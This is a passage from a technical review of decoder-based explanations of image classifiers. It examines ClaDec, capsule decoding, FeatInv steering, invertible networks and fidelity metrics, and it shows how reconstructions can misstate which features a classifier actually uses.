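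For birds, Wang and colleagues therefore replaced the decoder with a loss that makes activations similar for images of the same class. To see the effect of removing a concept, they looked up the photographs with the most similar activations. Removing the concept for the head of a yellow-headed blackbird brought more black-headed birds into the eight closest matches, while removing a concept for feet did not change the matches. The matches are real photographs, so a decoder could not have invented the black heads, but they don't show whether removing the concept changed the label.

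### Decoding one class at a time

In *Dynamic Routing Between Capsules*, Sabour, Frosst and Hinton (2017) divide the representation by class. Their network ends in ten capsules, one per digit, each a vector of 16 numbers. The vector's length indicates how likely it is that the digit is present, and its direction describes the digit's appearance. During training, they set every capsule except the correct digit's to zero, and a decoder of three fully connected layers reconstructs the image from the remaining capsule. They multiply the reconstruction error by 0.0005 so that it doesn't dominate the classification loss.

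Decoding a single capsule, the group of numbers that represents one digit, ties the picture to one class more closely than decoding a whole layer does. When two digits overlap in an image, decoding their capsules separately can produce a picture of each. Sabour and colleagues also changed single numbers within a capsule and found that some controlled properties such as the thickness, slant or width of the strokes.

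A capsule can encode properties such as stroke thickness even if they don't affect the predicted label. The class score depends on the length of the capsule's vector, so rotating the vector without changing its length could thicken the decoded strokes and leave the score unchanged. The choice of capsule also gives the decoder the digit's class, so a convincing 7 decoded from the capsule for 7 may show little more than the label.

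### The apple's colour without its label

An ordinary classifier's last layer has one score per class, so scores can be removed even though the classifier has no concepts or capsules. Dosovitskiy and Brox did this with the apple they recoloured from red to green and blue. They decoded AlexNet's 1,000 class scores in three versions: all of them, only the five largest with the rest set to zero, and all except the five largest.

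The quality of the reconstruction depended mostly on the 995 smallest scores and little on the five largest. Dosovitskiy and Brox connect this to "dark knowledge", the idea that the small probabilities a network assigns to the classes it did not choose carry more information than its prediction. For example, a blue apple and a red apple might both get a high score for "apple", but the blue one might also get slightly higher scores for blue objects.

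In this experiment, keeping only the five largest scores can't change the label as long as the largest is above zero, but it removes most of what the decoder needs to reconstruct the image. The reconstruction stays much the same when those five are removed, even though they include the winning class's score. Anyone who judged the scores' importance by the reconstruction would therefore conclude that the ones that determined the label hardly mattered.

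Colour did matter to AlexNet. Dosovitskiy and Brox recoloured apples, checked how the network classified them, and concluded that colour can be very important for classification. The partial reconstructions add only that the last layer's smaller scores still contain information about the colour.

They also set all but one activation in the last layer to zero, for example keeping only the one for "apple". The decoded pictures looked more like the average of all training images of a class than like a typical example of it. Only some were recognisable.

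The comparison between 5 and 995 scores may understate how much information the five largest carry. The decoder had trained on complete sets of scores, so it had never received five large scores with the rest set to zero. A decoder trained on only the five largest might have recovered more of the apple.

### Training a new decoder for each part

Schneider and Vlachos avoid this problem by training a separate ClaDec decoder for each group of neurons. They used the last convolutional layer of a VGG that classifies the clothes in Fashion-MNIST. In one experiment with nested groups, the reconstructions became steadily less detailed as the groups shrank, and from a single neuron a viewer could only guess the class.

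Another experiment used groups that shared no neurons, each containing about 2% of the layer. The decoder reconstructed some classes as a recognisable but generic item and others as faint overlays. One group of about ten neurons produced a blurred mixture of sneakers and trousers.

If all the neurons in a group are inactive for both sneakers and trousers, the decoder receives the same numbers for both and draws an average of the two images. This overlay shows which classes the group doesn't distinguish. The classifier may still separate them easily using other neurons.

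Neurons outside the group may contain the same information. Schneider and Vlachos point out that activations are often correlated, so a good reconstruction from one group doesn't mean that the information is only there. In the earlier example with two identical activations, a decoder trained on either $a$ or $b$ alone would draw the stroke perfectly, so neither result would show that the classifier uses only $b$.

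A new decoder also learns to fill in whatever usually accompanies the part it receives. If it were given neurons that respond only to the handles of bags, it would probably draw a whole bag. Retraining therefore shows what someone could infer from part of the representation. One can instead remove a part and keep the old decoder, which shows how much that decoder relied on the part, but neither experiment involves $g$.

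### Overlap and cancellation between channels

In the adjoint inversion method by Shu, the part of a class reconstruction from channels with positive weights and the part from channels with negative weights both showed the whole scene, but their sum concentrated on the animal. Shu explains this by writing each channel's image as

$$V_i = C_i B + \delta_i,$$

where $B$ is one picture common to all the channels, $C_i$ is how strongly channel $i$ contains it, and $\delta_i$ is what remains. With class weights $w_i$, the reconstruction is

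$$\sum_i w_i V_i = B\sum_i w_i C_i + \sum_i w_i \delta_i.$$

This equation holds by algebra for any classifier. Shu's empirical claims are that the channel images overlap heavily, so most of each one is $B$, and that the positive and negative weights nearly cancel in the first sum, so the second sum shows the animal. Shu calls the overlap "holographic" because each channel's image contains the whole scene, and calls the cancellation "destructive interference".

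To test the overlap, Shu measured how much of the channel images' total energy (the sum of their squared pixel values) lay along a single shared picture. The share was 77.4% for a ConvNeXt on birds and 95.9% for a ResNet-50 on pets. In four kinds of control, including shuffled pixels and channel images mixed between photographs, the share was at most 15.2% and 19.7%, respectively. Subtracting the average channel image from every channel reduced the shares to 13.4% and 24.1%, close to the controls' shares after the same subtraction. So the overlap is real for these images, and it is mainly one average picture that all the channels share.

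To measure the cancellation, Shu calculated the share of energy that fell on the bird. In the ConvNeXt's reconstructions for the correct class, this share was 42.5% for the positive and negative parts taken separately and 72.2% for their sum. The birds filled roughly 40% to 55% of the photographs, so the separate parts were hardly concentrated on them.

It is less clear that the overlap comes from the classifier. Shu trains the corrections between stages to make the combined channel images resemble the photograph, and that training could itself put the scene into every channel. Some of Shu's controls vary the training. The table shows how evenly the energy of the channel images was spread (1 is perfectly even) and how similar the combined reconstruction was to the photograph (1 is identical).

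| Training of the corrections | Birds: spread | Birds: similarity | Pets: spread | Pets: similarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 0.894 | 0.378 | 0.899 | 0.473 |
| None | 0.869 | 0.014 | 0.858 | 0.068 |
| Standard plus a weak penalty on spread | 0.739 | 0.472 | 0.826 | 0.452 |

Without training, the energy was spread almost as widely, but the result barely resembled the photograph. A wide spread is therefore not evidence that a channel contains the scene. With a weak penalty on spread, the channel images became more local, and the reconstruction got better for birds and only slightly worse for pets. The classifiers' weights stayed the same, so how much of the scene appears in each channel's image depends partly on how Shu trains the corrections, and "holographic" may describe the method as much as the network.

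Shu's strongest evidence about the classifier comes from the Birman experiment, where removing the channels most concentrated on the cat's tail lowered the probability of "Birman" more than removing random ones. Even with only 40% of the channels removed, the probability was 0.84, against 0.90 for random removal. This meets the condition for a causal claim about the channels, since removing them changed $g$'s output and the random removal serves as a control. It doesn't show that the classifier relies on tails, because a channel whose image is bright at the tail may also respond to fur elsewhere. Covering the tails in the photographs would test whether the classifier relies on them.

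The channels are also highly redundant. When Shu removed 90% of a ConvNeXt's final channels and trained a new linear classifier on the rest, accuracy on CIFAR-100 fell only from 88.2% to 87.5%. As with Schneider and Vlachos's retrained decoders, the new classifier's accuracy shows what the remaining channels contain, but the original classifier may have used the channels that Shu removed.

### Changing features instead of removing them

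Researchers sometimes check what a concept in a language model means by strengthening it and reading the text the model then produces. A well-known example is the Golden Gate Bridge feature in Claude 3 Sonnet. An image classifier outputs only labels, so a similar experiment reveals much less. Neukirch and colleagues propose using FeatInv, their diffusion decoder, to turn the classifier's edited features into a picture. They call this visualising concept steering.

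A concept in this sense can be a single neuron, a direction in feature space or a larger subspace. Take a direction $u$ of length 1, and let $f$ be the features in one grid cell. The simplest way to steer is to multiply the part of $f$ along $u$ by a factor $\gamma$:

$$f' = f + (\gamma - 1)(f \cdot u)\,u.$$

With $\gamma = 0$ the concept disappears, and with $\gamma = 2$ it doubles.

FeatInv decodes the last layer that has a grid. In ResNet50, only an average over the cells and one layer of weights follow, so it is easy to calculate the effect on the decision. If $w_c$ contains the weights for class $c$ and $\bar{f}$ is the average of $f$ over the cells, the score changes by

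$$(\gamma - 1)(\bar{f}\cdot u)(w_c \cdot u).$$

When $w_c \cdot u = 0$, steering does not change the score for $c$, however much the picture changes. Reporting $w_c \cdot u$ beside each steered picture would take almost no effort.

Passing the steered picture back through the classifier would be a poorer test, because a new label may be due to an object the diffusion model drew and not to the change in the features. When Neukirch and colleagues gave reconstructions from ResNet50's features to SwinV2, the top label matched the original prediction 65% of the time, slightly more often than when ResNet50 classified them itself. The pictures evidently contain objects that any good classifier would recognise. A diffusion decoder also produces different pictures from different starting noise, so a fair comparison has to use the same noise before and after steering, or many samples of each.

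Allakhverdov and colleagues looked for edits with a known meaning. They worked with SigLIP, an image encoder trained to match pictures with captions, and asked which change to its features corresponds to swapping red and blue in the picture. They made swapped copies of many photographs, computed the features of both versions, and fitted a matrix $Q$ that minimises

$$\sum_j \lVert Q f_j - f_j^{*}\rVert^2,$$

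where $f_j$ and $f_j^{*}$ are the features at the same grid position before and after the swap. They required $Q$ to preserve lengths and to undo itself when applied twice, since swapping two colours twice restores the picture.

A matrix with both properties can only keep a direction as it is or reverse it. This suits a swap of red and blue, which keeps their sum and reverses their difference. If a pixel has red 0.9 and blue 0.1, the sum stays at 1 and the difference goes from 0.8 to −0.8. Allakhverdov and colleagues report that such edits change the colours of the decoded picture predictably.

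They also fitted a matrix for dimming blue by a constant factor. Halving the blue ten times leaves about a thousandth of it, so repeating the edit approaches removing blue entirely. The matrix should therefore keep some directions unchanged and shrink all the others, and they report that the fitted matrix does this.

These edits are more convincing than most because $Q$ is fitted to the encoder's features for real pairs of pictures, and the decoder only displays the result. The edits show how SigLIP encodes colour, but not whether that encoding affects any decision. To test that, someone could pass the edited features of a red car to the part of SigLIP that matches captions and check whether they match "a blue car" better than the original features did.

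Allakhverdov and colleagues' third edit turns features of greyscale photographs into features of colour ones. They argue that if one linear edit can do this, the feature space must have learned which colours things usually have. But a decoder trained on colour photographs has learned that too, as the green lawns decoded from HOG features showed. The edit might only remove a sign that the picture is grey, with the green coming from the decoder. Comparing the edited features directly with those of the real colour photograph would settle this without a decoder.

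### Representations that no image produces

No photograph might produce the edited representation. The decoder has not trained on such representations, so its picture may reflect how it handles unfamiliar input more than what the edit removed. This risk varies between methods. A BotCL concept is often zero anyway, though setting it to zero may still create a new combination with the other concepts. $Q$ moves SigLIP's features towards those of an actual picture. Setting 995 of AlexNet's class scores to zero probably produces a set of scores far from any that AlexNet would give a real image.

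In another experiment, Dosovitskiy and Brox set a random half of a layer's activations to zero. As a partial precaution, they rescaled the rest so that the vector kept its original length. The reconstructions were still worse than when they kept every active unit and erased only the strengths of the activations. In the fully connected layers FC6 and FC7, they also erased the strengths and removed half of the activations together. This did substantial damage when they removed a random half, but little when they removed the weakest half.

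A natural-looking picture doesn't show that the edit was harmless. Dosovitskiy and Brox also decoded mixtures of the activations of two photographs. Mixtures from CONV5 gave one picture laid over the other, which a viewer would recognise as artificial. Mixtures from FC6 gave pictures that changed smoothly from one image into the other, even though the activations in between may not match those of any photograph. Nearly every output of a diffusion decoder looks like a photograph, so viewers can't rely on visible artifacts to spot a harmful edit.

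One way to check is to run the decoded picture through the classifier again and compare its activations with $h'$. If they are much further from $h'$ than the activations of an unedited reconstruction are from $h$, the picture does not represent the edit. This comparison has limited precision for FeatInv, because even its unedited reconstructions match the original activations only loosely. The rest of the classifier was not trained on unnatural representations either, so a change in $g(h')$ can also be an artefact. Comparing it with the changes caused by random edits of the same size helps to rule that out.

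## Does the classifier use what the decoder reconstructs?

Editing activations and measuring the effect on the classifier's output takes a separate experiment for every feature. Schneider and Vlachos hypothesize that a layer mainly preserves what classification needs, which, if true, would offer a shortcut. They write that "omitted concepts are not relevant", and that where a reconstruction is blurry, the classifier does not need the fine detail. They support this with a linear model small enough to work through by hand.

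### The linear argument

Suppose an input has two attributes, $x_1$ and $x_2$. An encoder $E$ compresses them into a single number, $y = E \cdot x$, and a decoder $R$ reconstructs both from that number, $\hat{x} = R\,y$. In a reference autoencoder, $E$ and $R$ are both trained to minimise the average of $\lVert x - R\,(E \cdot x)\rVert^2$. The optimal $E$ is the first principal component, the direction in which the inputs vary most. In a classifier, the task determines $E$ and only $R$ is trained to minimise reconstruction error, so Schneider and Vlachos expect the decoder to reconstruct task-relevant attributes relatively well.

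Attributes that tend to occur together complicate this. Let $x_2$ measure how much an animal's shape resembles a cow and $x_1$ how green the background is. Both have mean 0, their variances are 1 and 4, and their covariance is 1.6, because cows often stand on grass. The classifier reads only the shape, so $y = x_2$. If the decoder draws the background as $r\,x_2$, its expected squared error is

$$\mathbb{E}\big[(x_1 - r\,x_2)^2\big] = 4 - 3.2\,r + r^2,$$

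which is lowest at $r = 1.6$, where it equals 1.44. The decoder therefore recovers $1 - 1.44/4 = 64\%$ of the variance in the background, although changing the background alone never changes the classifier's output.

| Decoder | Background ($x_1$) recovered | Shape ($x_2$) recovered |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on the classifier | 64% | 100% |
| Reference autoencoder | 99% | 74% |

The table partly supports Schneider and Vlachos. The classifier's decoder reconstructs the attribute that matters more accurately than the reference does, and the other attribute less accurately. But a viewer who sees a mostly correct green background in the reconstruction could easily conclude that the classifier relies on grass.

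The 64% comes from the correlation between background and shape in the pictures. With a covariance of 1, the decoder would recover 25% of the background's variance, and with a covariance of 2 it would recover all of it, even though the classifier would be the same. The decoder infers the background from the shape, much as the decoders for greyscale HOG features inferred green from the texture of grass. An atypical picture, such as a cow on a beach, would reveal this. With $x_1 = -3$ and $x_2 = 1$, the decoder would draw a green background, with a value of 1.6.

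### Layers with room to spare

The linear argument also depends on a tight bottleneck. Schneider and Vlachos note that a non-linear encoder could in theory store any amount of information in a single number. For example, it could interleave the digits of 0.12 and 0.34 to get 0.1324, from which a suitable decoder could recover both.

Real layers have many activations, and even a layer with two can retain information that the classifier doesn't use. Suppose a layer passes on both $x_1$ and $x_2$ unchanged, and the final weights are 0 and 1. A decoder recovers both attributes perfectly, but the classifier ignores $x_1$. The decoder can even reconstruct an unused attribute more accurately than a used one. If the layer keeps $x_1$ exactly but only the sign of $x_2$, and the label depends only on that sign, the decoder will reconstruct $x_1$ perfectly and $x_2$ only roughly.

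Jacobsen, Smeulders and Oyallon (2018) built *i-RevNet*, a full-size classifier that loses no information about the image before its final stage. Each block splits its input into two halves, $a$ and $b$. It passes on $b$ unchanged and replaces $a$ with $a + F(b)$, where $F$ is an ordinary stack of convolutional layers. Because $b$ is still available, subtracting $F(b)$ restores $a$ exactly. For example, if $a = 3$, $b = 2$ and $F(b) = b^2$, the block outputs 2 and 7, and $7 - 2^2$ gives back 3.

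One version got 24.7% of ImageNet validation images wrong, the same as a standard 50-layer ResNet, but it had 181 million weights compared with the ResNet's 26 million. A version with 29 million weights got 26.7% wrong. A network can therefore classify well without discarding information before its final stage. An exact inverse applied at that point would return the original photograph whether the label was right or wrong, which is the outcome Giulivi and colleagues warned about.

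Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues (2018), in *Excessive Invariance Causes Adversarial Vulnerability*, used the first 1,000 outputs of a related invertible network as ImageNet class scores and ignored the rest. They combined the class scores from one photograph with the remaining outputs from another, then ran the network backwards. The resulting picture looked like the second photograph but produced exactly the class scores of the first, so the outputs the classifier ignored mostly determined what a viewer sees.

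This network's error rate was 29.5%, close to that of a ResNet-18. Jacobsen and colleagues also searched for and found images with different content but nearly matching scores for an ordinary ResNet-152. They attribute this partly to the usual classification loss, which trains the scores to predict the label but doesn't require the network to use every relevant feature. The combined pictures show that a decoder given all the outputs would reconstruct mostly content that the classifier ignores. Because these pictures are artificial, they don't show how often ordinary photographs would cause such errors.

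An exact inverse is more useful when combined with the final weights. *Decision Explanation and Feature Importance for Invertible Networks* (2019) treats an invertible classifier as an invertible transformation followed by a linear classifier. The linear classifier's weights show what the decision uses. They also determine the boundary between two classes, which the inverse can map back to images.

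### A stroke too small to matter to the decoder

A classifier can also use something that the reconstruction leaves out. If a decoder omits a 12-pixel stroke from a 32 × 32 pixel image, drawing 0 where the original has 1, it adds only $12/1{,}024 \approx 0.012$ to the mean squared error. Making every pixel too bright by 0.11 would add about the same amount.

The classifier may give those 12 pixels far more weight. Suppose its score for "9" minus its score for "7" is $s/2 - 3$, where $s$ is the total ink in the 12 pixels. With the stroke, $s = 12$, so the difference is $3$ and the label is "9". Without it, $s = 0$, so the difference is $-3$ and the label is "7". A decoder with limited capacity would reduce its reconstruction error more by getting the overall brightness right than by drawing the stroke that decides the label.

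Palacio and colleagues' autoencoder had the same problem with photographs, since its nearly perfect reconstructions lowered the classifiers' accuracy before fine-tuning.

A reconstruction can show features that the classifier doesn't use and omit features that it does. A feature that appears may only be correlated with what the classifier uses, or the later weights may discard it. A missing feature may have been too small to affect the decoder's training, or the layer may hold it in a form that the decoder can't extract.

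### Counting objects

In *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa*, Huang and Chang (2025) found both mismatches in a 12-layer vision transformer. They had trained it to count between one and ten black squares and rectangles, which it did with 100% accuracy. The network has a token for each image patch and a class token, from which it computes its answer.

Huang and Chang trained linear probes, simple classifiers that predict the count from one token's activations, to find out what each token contained. They also copied activations between images to find out what the network used. For example, they ran the network on an image with two objects and on the same image with one object removed. They copied the activations of the remaining object's token from the two-object run into the one-object run, one layer at a time, and checked whether the answer changed.

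In the middle layers, copying that token changed the answer from 1 to 2, even though both images contained the same object. But the probes could decode the count from object tokens only weakly at that depth. In the final layers, the probes decoded the count from object tokens with over 90% accuracy, but copying those tokens had no effect. The probes also decoded the count from the class token with over 90% accuracy by the middle layers, but copying the class token changed the answer only in the final layers.

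Huang and Chang tentatively suggest that the middle layers are still moving information from the object tokens to the class token, and that this transfer has finished by the final layers. At that point the object tokens still contain the count, but the answer no longer depends on them.

The weak results in the middle layers may be partly due to the probes, since a non-linear probe might have predicted the count more accurately. The experiments also cover only one network and one artificial task, and the copying used 20 pairs of images. The probes predicted a number rather than an image, but the same problem applies to image decoders.

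### How much does training remove?

These examples show that a classifier can keep information it doesn't use, but training might still remove much of that information. Hermann and Lampinen (2020) tested this in *What shapes feature representations?* with images whose shape, texture and colour varied independently. They trained AlexNets and ResNet-50s to classify the images by one of these attributes, then checked how well a linear classifier could predict each of the three from the networks' activations.

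Before training, colour was perfectly decodable from AlexNet's last convolutional layer, and shape and texture were decodable well above chance. Training made the relevant attribute easier to decode, unless it was already perfectly decodable. It made the irrelevant ones harder to decode, but they stayed above chance. The hypothesis behind ClaDec is therefore right about the direction of the change, but training only partly suppressed the irrelevant attributes.

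When two attributes each predicted the label perfectly, the networks favoured colour over shape and shape over texture. The less favoured attribute sometimes became harder to decode than in an untrained network. So an object's texture could be useful for the task even if it is missing from the reconstruction and this network relies on something else.

Schneider and Vlachos measured how the classifier's training affects ClaDec. They stopped training a VGG on Fashion-MNIST after different numbers of epochs (complete passes through the training images) and trained a new decoder at each stopping point.

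| Epochs | Classifier's accuracy | ClaDec error | Reference error | Evaluation accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.100 | 5.445 | 3.333 | 0.850 |
| 1 | 0.506 | 6.417 | 3.300 | 0.880 |
| 4 | 0.885 | 6.608 | 3.299 | 0.893 |
| 16 | 0.902 | 6.233 | 3.334 | 0.896 |
| 64 | 0.904 | 6.081 | 3.341 | 0.895 |

The lowest ClaDec error came from the network with random weights. That network could only guess the class, yet a new classifier reached an accuracy of 0.85 on images decoded from it. Good reconstructions, and even reconstructions that clearly show the class, are therefore possible when the classifier has learned nothing. (Researchers also use random weights to test saliency maps.)

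Training for four epochs raised the error by 21%, and further training reduced it to 12% above the starting point. Schneider and Vlachos suggest that optimizing the weights for classification removes some of the good properties of random weights, and that the encodings are noisy early in training.

The random network also complicates the comparison with the reference autoencoder. After 64 epochs, the classifier's error exceeds the reference error by 2.74. For the random network, the difference is 2.11, or 77% as much. Most of the gap between the classifier and the reference could therefore arise because the classifier's encoder was not trained to reproduce images. The figures don't prove this, since the trained network may lose different details from the random one. A decoder trained on a random network would still be a useful second reference. If it also lost the grey tones of a handbag,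 for example, their absence from the trained classifier's reconstruction would be weak evidence of what that classifier had learned.

### Why random weights preserve so much

Schneider and Vlachos explain the result with random projections. Treat an image as a list of 1,024 numbers, and multiply it by a table $P$ with $k$ rows of random numbers that have mean 0 and variance $1/k$. Each row produces one randomly weighted sum of the pixels. For any two images $x$ and $x'$,

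$$\mathbb{E}\,\lVert Px - Px'\rVert^2 = \lVert x - x'\rVert^2,$$

so the squared distance between them stays the same on average. If the random numbers follow a normal distribution, the typical relative deviation from this average is $\sqrt{2/k}$. The VGG's last convolutional layer has 512 activations, and for $k = 512$ the deviation is about 6%. The Johnson–Lindenstrauss lemma shows more generally that a random projection can approximately preserve all the distances within a large set of points.

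Images that look different therefore get different outputs, and a decoder can learn which outputs belong to which images. The 512 sums could not determine 1,024 arbitrary pixels, but pictures of clothes are far from arbitrary, so the decoder can fill in much of the missing detail from its image prior. This explains the experiment only approximately, because the lemma applies to linear projections, while the VGG repeatedly sets negative values to zero.

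### Compression predicts more than depth

In October 2026, Spiridonov, Rahmansetayesh and Baldi (2026), in *Layer-Wise Input Recoverability in Deep Neural Networks*, compared trained and random weights in nine ImageNet classifiers. They did not reconstruct the whole image. They measured how much of a convolutional layer's own input a decoder could recover from that layer's output, one small patch at a time. For a patch $X$ and its reconstruction $\hat{X}$, recoverability is

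$$R^2 = 1 - \frac{\mathrm{MSE}(X,\hat{X})}{\mathrm{Var}(X)},$$

which is 1 for a perfect reconstruction and 0 for one no better than always drawing the average patch. The main decoder was linear, and its best weights have an exact solution, so poor training could not affect the result.

In seven of the networks, recoverability fell from about 1 at the first layer whose filters cover more than one grid cell to between 0.1 and 0.4 at the last such layer. This matches the usual finding that reconstructions get worse with depth. In MobileNetV2 it fell only to 0.66, and in EfficientNet-B0 it rose from 0.49 to 0.79 at the last of these layers.

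Compression predicted how much a decoder could recover more consistently than depth did. Spiridonov and colleagues measured compression as the number of principal components needed to capture 98% of the variation in a layer's input patches, divided by the number of output channels. Decoders recovered less from layers with higher ratios, with rank correlations between −0.55 and −0.91 in the eight networks that had enough layers to analyse. Depth correlated very strongly with recoverability in VGG16 (−0.97), but not significantly in ResNet50 (−0.28) or MobileNetV2 (−0.18).

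Four ResNet50 layers each take patches of 1,152 numbers and output 128, but their recoverability was 0.52, 0.85, 0.52 and 0.38. The corresponding compression ratios were 6.9, 3.5, 6.8 and 7.6. The second layer had the highest recoverability because its input patches varied in fewer ways, so the same 128 channels could represent more of that variation.

To isolate the effect of training, Spiridonov and colleagues replaced one layer's weights with random ones while keeping its input the same. Across the nine networks and four more trained on smaller images, trained weights gave lower average recoverability in ten and higher in three. The difference was less than 0.05 in every network except AlexNet, where it was −0.103.

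A small average difference can result from larger effects that cancel out. Copying the trained filters' singular vectors (the patterns they respond to) into random weights usually raised recoverability. Copying how unevenly the filters respond to those patterns lowered it, as did copying how often their activations are zero. In ResNet50, the three effects were +0.035, −0.021 and −0.022, while the overall difference was −0.003.

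Blur in a reconstruction from a deep layer may therefore come largely from the layer's limited number of channels. The study can't establish this for whole images, because small losses accumulate over many layers and the earlier trained layers have already shaped each layer's input. How well a feature can be recovered also depends on the decoder, and features that vary a lot are easier to recover. In a simplified model of two ResNet18 layers, the trained filters passed on less information than random ones but allowed a more accurate reconstruction when there was little noise.

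### A causal test outside image classification

Very few studies have directly compared how well a decoder can reconstruct each part of a picture with how much a model uses that part. Zhou, Jiang and colleagues made this comparison in *Pixel Decodability Is Not a Compression Signal* (2026), but they studied cached visual tokens in two vision-language models, not image classifiers. These models answer questions about a picture and cache activations for each part of it while producing the answer. Deleting the activations for unimportant parts saves memory, so Zhou and colleagues asked whether pixel reconstructions could identify those parts.

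One study used questions about text in photographs and divided each photograph into 16 regions. A decoder reconstructed the pixels from the model's cache, and the reconstruction gave each region a score for how much visible content its activations held. The study then blocked the model's access to one region at a time and measured how much the probability of the correct answer fell.

Across 72 test photographs, the two measures were essentially unrelated. After adjusting for texture, position and attention, the rank correlation was −0.009 for Gemma-4-12B and −0.052 for InternVL3.5-8B, and both confidence intervals included zero. The attention each region received weakly predicted its effect on the answer (0.113 and 0.120), so the test could detect a weak relationship. This makes the lack of one for reconstructions more convincing.

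After adjusting for the same factors, Zhou and colleagues found that deleting the regions with the most reconstructable content was no safer than deleting random regions. When they deleted individual tokens instead, removing the most reconstructable half or three quarters was somewhat safer than removing random tokens. If anything, tokens with more reconstructable content were less necessary to the model.

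Blocking a single region can understate its importance if other regions hold the same information. The decoder's scores also came from the picture alone, while the attention scores took the question into account. A classifier always performs the same task, so its activations might follow that task more closely. Still, the result is a reason not to assume that the parts of a picture that the decoder reconstructs best are the ones that matter most.

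### When a failed reconstruction is informative

A failure to reconstruct a feature can be better evidence about what the classifier uses than a success. If a layer is the only route to the output and no decoder could find any trace of the feature in it, the later layers couldn't either. In their 2020 paper, Schneider and Vlachos attribute the blur in ClaDec's pictures mainly to the classifier because the reference autoencoder's pictures are much sharper.

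Nobody can try every decoder, so the strength of the inference depends on which ones were tried. The decoder should be powerful enough that enlarging it no longer helps, and a reference should succeed with a layer of the same size. The first condition is hard to meet. When Spiridonov and colleagues made their decoders' hidden layers four times wider, recoverability still changed by at least 0.01 in over half the cases with a real bottleneck. For a small feature such as the 12-pixel stroke, it would also help to train a network only to detect whether the stroke is present, so that the other 1,012 pixels don't outweigh it in training.

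Even a perfect decoder can miss a feature that earlier layers used, as might have happened with the handbags' grey tones. One can test for this by changing the feature in the original image and comparing the layer's activations before and after. If the activations are identical, the output must be too. If they differ, the classifier's new output shows whether the change mattered.

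## How are these explanations tested with numbers?

A reconstruction is only a picture, so researchers have scored it indirectly. A misleading explanation can pass any of the tests they have used. They have fed reconstructions back into the classifier, trained new classifiers on them, covered parts of the original image, and compared highlighted regions with objects that people marked by hand.

### Feeding the reconstruction back

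If a reconstruction shows what a layer encoded, it should produce roughly the same activations in that layer as the original image. Re-encoding tests this by passing the reconstruction $\hat{X}$ through the classifier and comparing $L(\hat{X})$ with $L(X)$, or comparing the classifier's labels for the two images.

A raw distance between activations means little, because 0.1 may be large for one layer and tiny for another. In their first paper, Mahendran and Vedaldi therefore divided this distance by the average distance between the activations of different photographs. Their error at AlexNet's last layer was 8.5%, so the reconstruction's class scores were about 12 times closer to the original's than another photograph's would be on average.

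This score works well for comparing two methods on the same features. HOGgle, an earlier method for inverting HOG features, had an error of 66%, compared with 28% for Mahendran and Vedaldi's search. But the score is a poor measure of how much of an image the features retain. The search had almost the same error on a variant of HOG (10.7%) as on SIFT features computed over the whole image (10.9%), but the pictures from SIFT were much more detailed.

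Reconstructions with lower error can be harder to interpret. At AlexNet's last layer, making the smoothness penalty 100 times weaker reduced the error from 8.5% to 5.3%, but Mahendran and Vedaldi preferred the stronger penalty because its pictures were easier to interpret.

In their longer study, Mahendran and Vedaldi measured error as the squared distance between the reconstruction's activations and the original's, divided by the squared length of the original's activations. Their search could reach an error of 10% to 20%, which means the distance was still 32% to 45% of the length of the original's activations. They judged this close enough because the classifier usually gave the reconstruction the same label as the original.

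A label is only a coarse check, though. In reconstructions from a deep layer of VGG-VD, a monkey's eye was about 20% larger than in the photograph, and the patches of an abstract painting were about 70% larger. Mahendran and Vedaldi conclude that the deepest layers treat the original and several scrambled versions of its parts as equivalent. Many other images would therefore pass the same test as a reconstruction, including the original photograph, which would get a perfect score but explains nothing about the classifier's decision.

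Even a decoder that minimizes squared error perfectly can fail the test, because the average of several images with the same activations does not generally have those activations itself. Take the four-pixel images $A = (0, 1, 0, 0)$ and $B = (0, 0, 1, 0)$ again, and suppose that the layer outputs only the brightness of the brightest pixel, which is 1 for both. If $A$ is three times as common as $B$, the best drawing under squared error is their weighted average, $(0, 0.75, 0.25, 0)$, for which the layer outputs 0.75 instead of 1.

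Something similar may happen with ClaDec. Schneider and Vlachos report a classifier loss of 4.4 for the VGG and 4.9 for the ResNet on reconstructions of Fashion-MNIST images made without the added classification loss. A classifier that gave all ten classes the same probability would have a loss of only $\ln 10 \approx 2.3$. These numbers need caution, because some other figures in the same column are inconsistent and a few very confident mistakes can raise an average a lot. But if they are roughly right, the classifiers often misclassified the reconstructions meant to show what they had registered.

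FeatInv's diffusion decoder avoids blur, but many of its label matches may not come from the details of the activations, since the underlying image generator produced nearly as many matches from class names alone. The matches also carry over to other classifiers. On reconstructions from ConvNeXt's features, SwinV2 had a label match of 80%, higher than ConvNeXt's own 76%. Neukirch and colleagues present this as a sign of robustness, but it also makes a label match poor evidence of what is peculiar to ConvNeXt, which an explanation of ConvNeXt should show.

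Comparing activations is more specific, but Neukirch and colleagues report the median similarity over all the grid cells, which can hide local errors. A small object might occupy three of the 49 cells in ResNet50's grid, and the reconstruction could be completely wrong in all three while the median hardly changed. For an explanation of one decision, a map of each cell's similarity would be more useful than a single number.

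### Training a new classifier on the pictures

Schneider and Vlachos reason that a faithful explanation of a good classifier should help someone else learn the same task. They train a new classifier on ClaDec's reconstructions, using the true labels, and another with the same architecture on the reconstructions from the reference autoencoder. Their measure of fidelity is the difference in accuracy,

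$$\Delta\mathrm{Acc} = \mathrm{Acc}(\text{trained on ClaDec}) - \mathrm{Acc}(\text{trained on reference}).$$

Outperforming the reference reconstructions is harder than beating random guessing, because the reference reconstructions usually resemble the originals more closely than ClaDec's pictures do. If the new classifier still learns better from ClaDec's pictures, they must contain the information needed for classification in a more usable form. The CIFAR-100 results are averages over five runs.

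| Layer decoded | VGG: ClaDec | VGG: reference | ResNet: ClaDec | ResNet: reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Last | 0.31 | 0.37 | 0.389 | 0.508 |
| Second-last | 0.41 | 0.37 | 0.602 | 0.532 |
| Third-last | 0.43 | 0.37 | 0.601 | 0.583 |
| Fourth-last | 0.48 | 0.41 | 0.607 | 0.592 |
| Fifth-last | 0.49 | 0.43 | 0.604 | 0.605 |

ClaDec does better at most layers. The most striking case is the ResNet's second-last layer, where the new classifier learned more from ClaDec's reconstructions even though their error was 0.057, compared with 0.002 for the reference's.

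At the last layer, the reference does clearly better with both architectures. Schneider and Vlachos point out that only a few of the classifier's neurons are usually active there, and that the reconstructions are blurry or show a generic member of the class. The layer still contains class information, since its 100 scores determine the classifier's label. Both original classifiers were more than 45% accurate, and a new classifier given the scores directly could match them by picking the largest. Given the reconstructions instead, it reached only 31% and 38.9%, so the decoder must have lost class information when it turned the scores into pixels.

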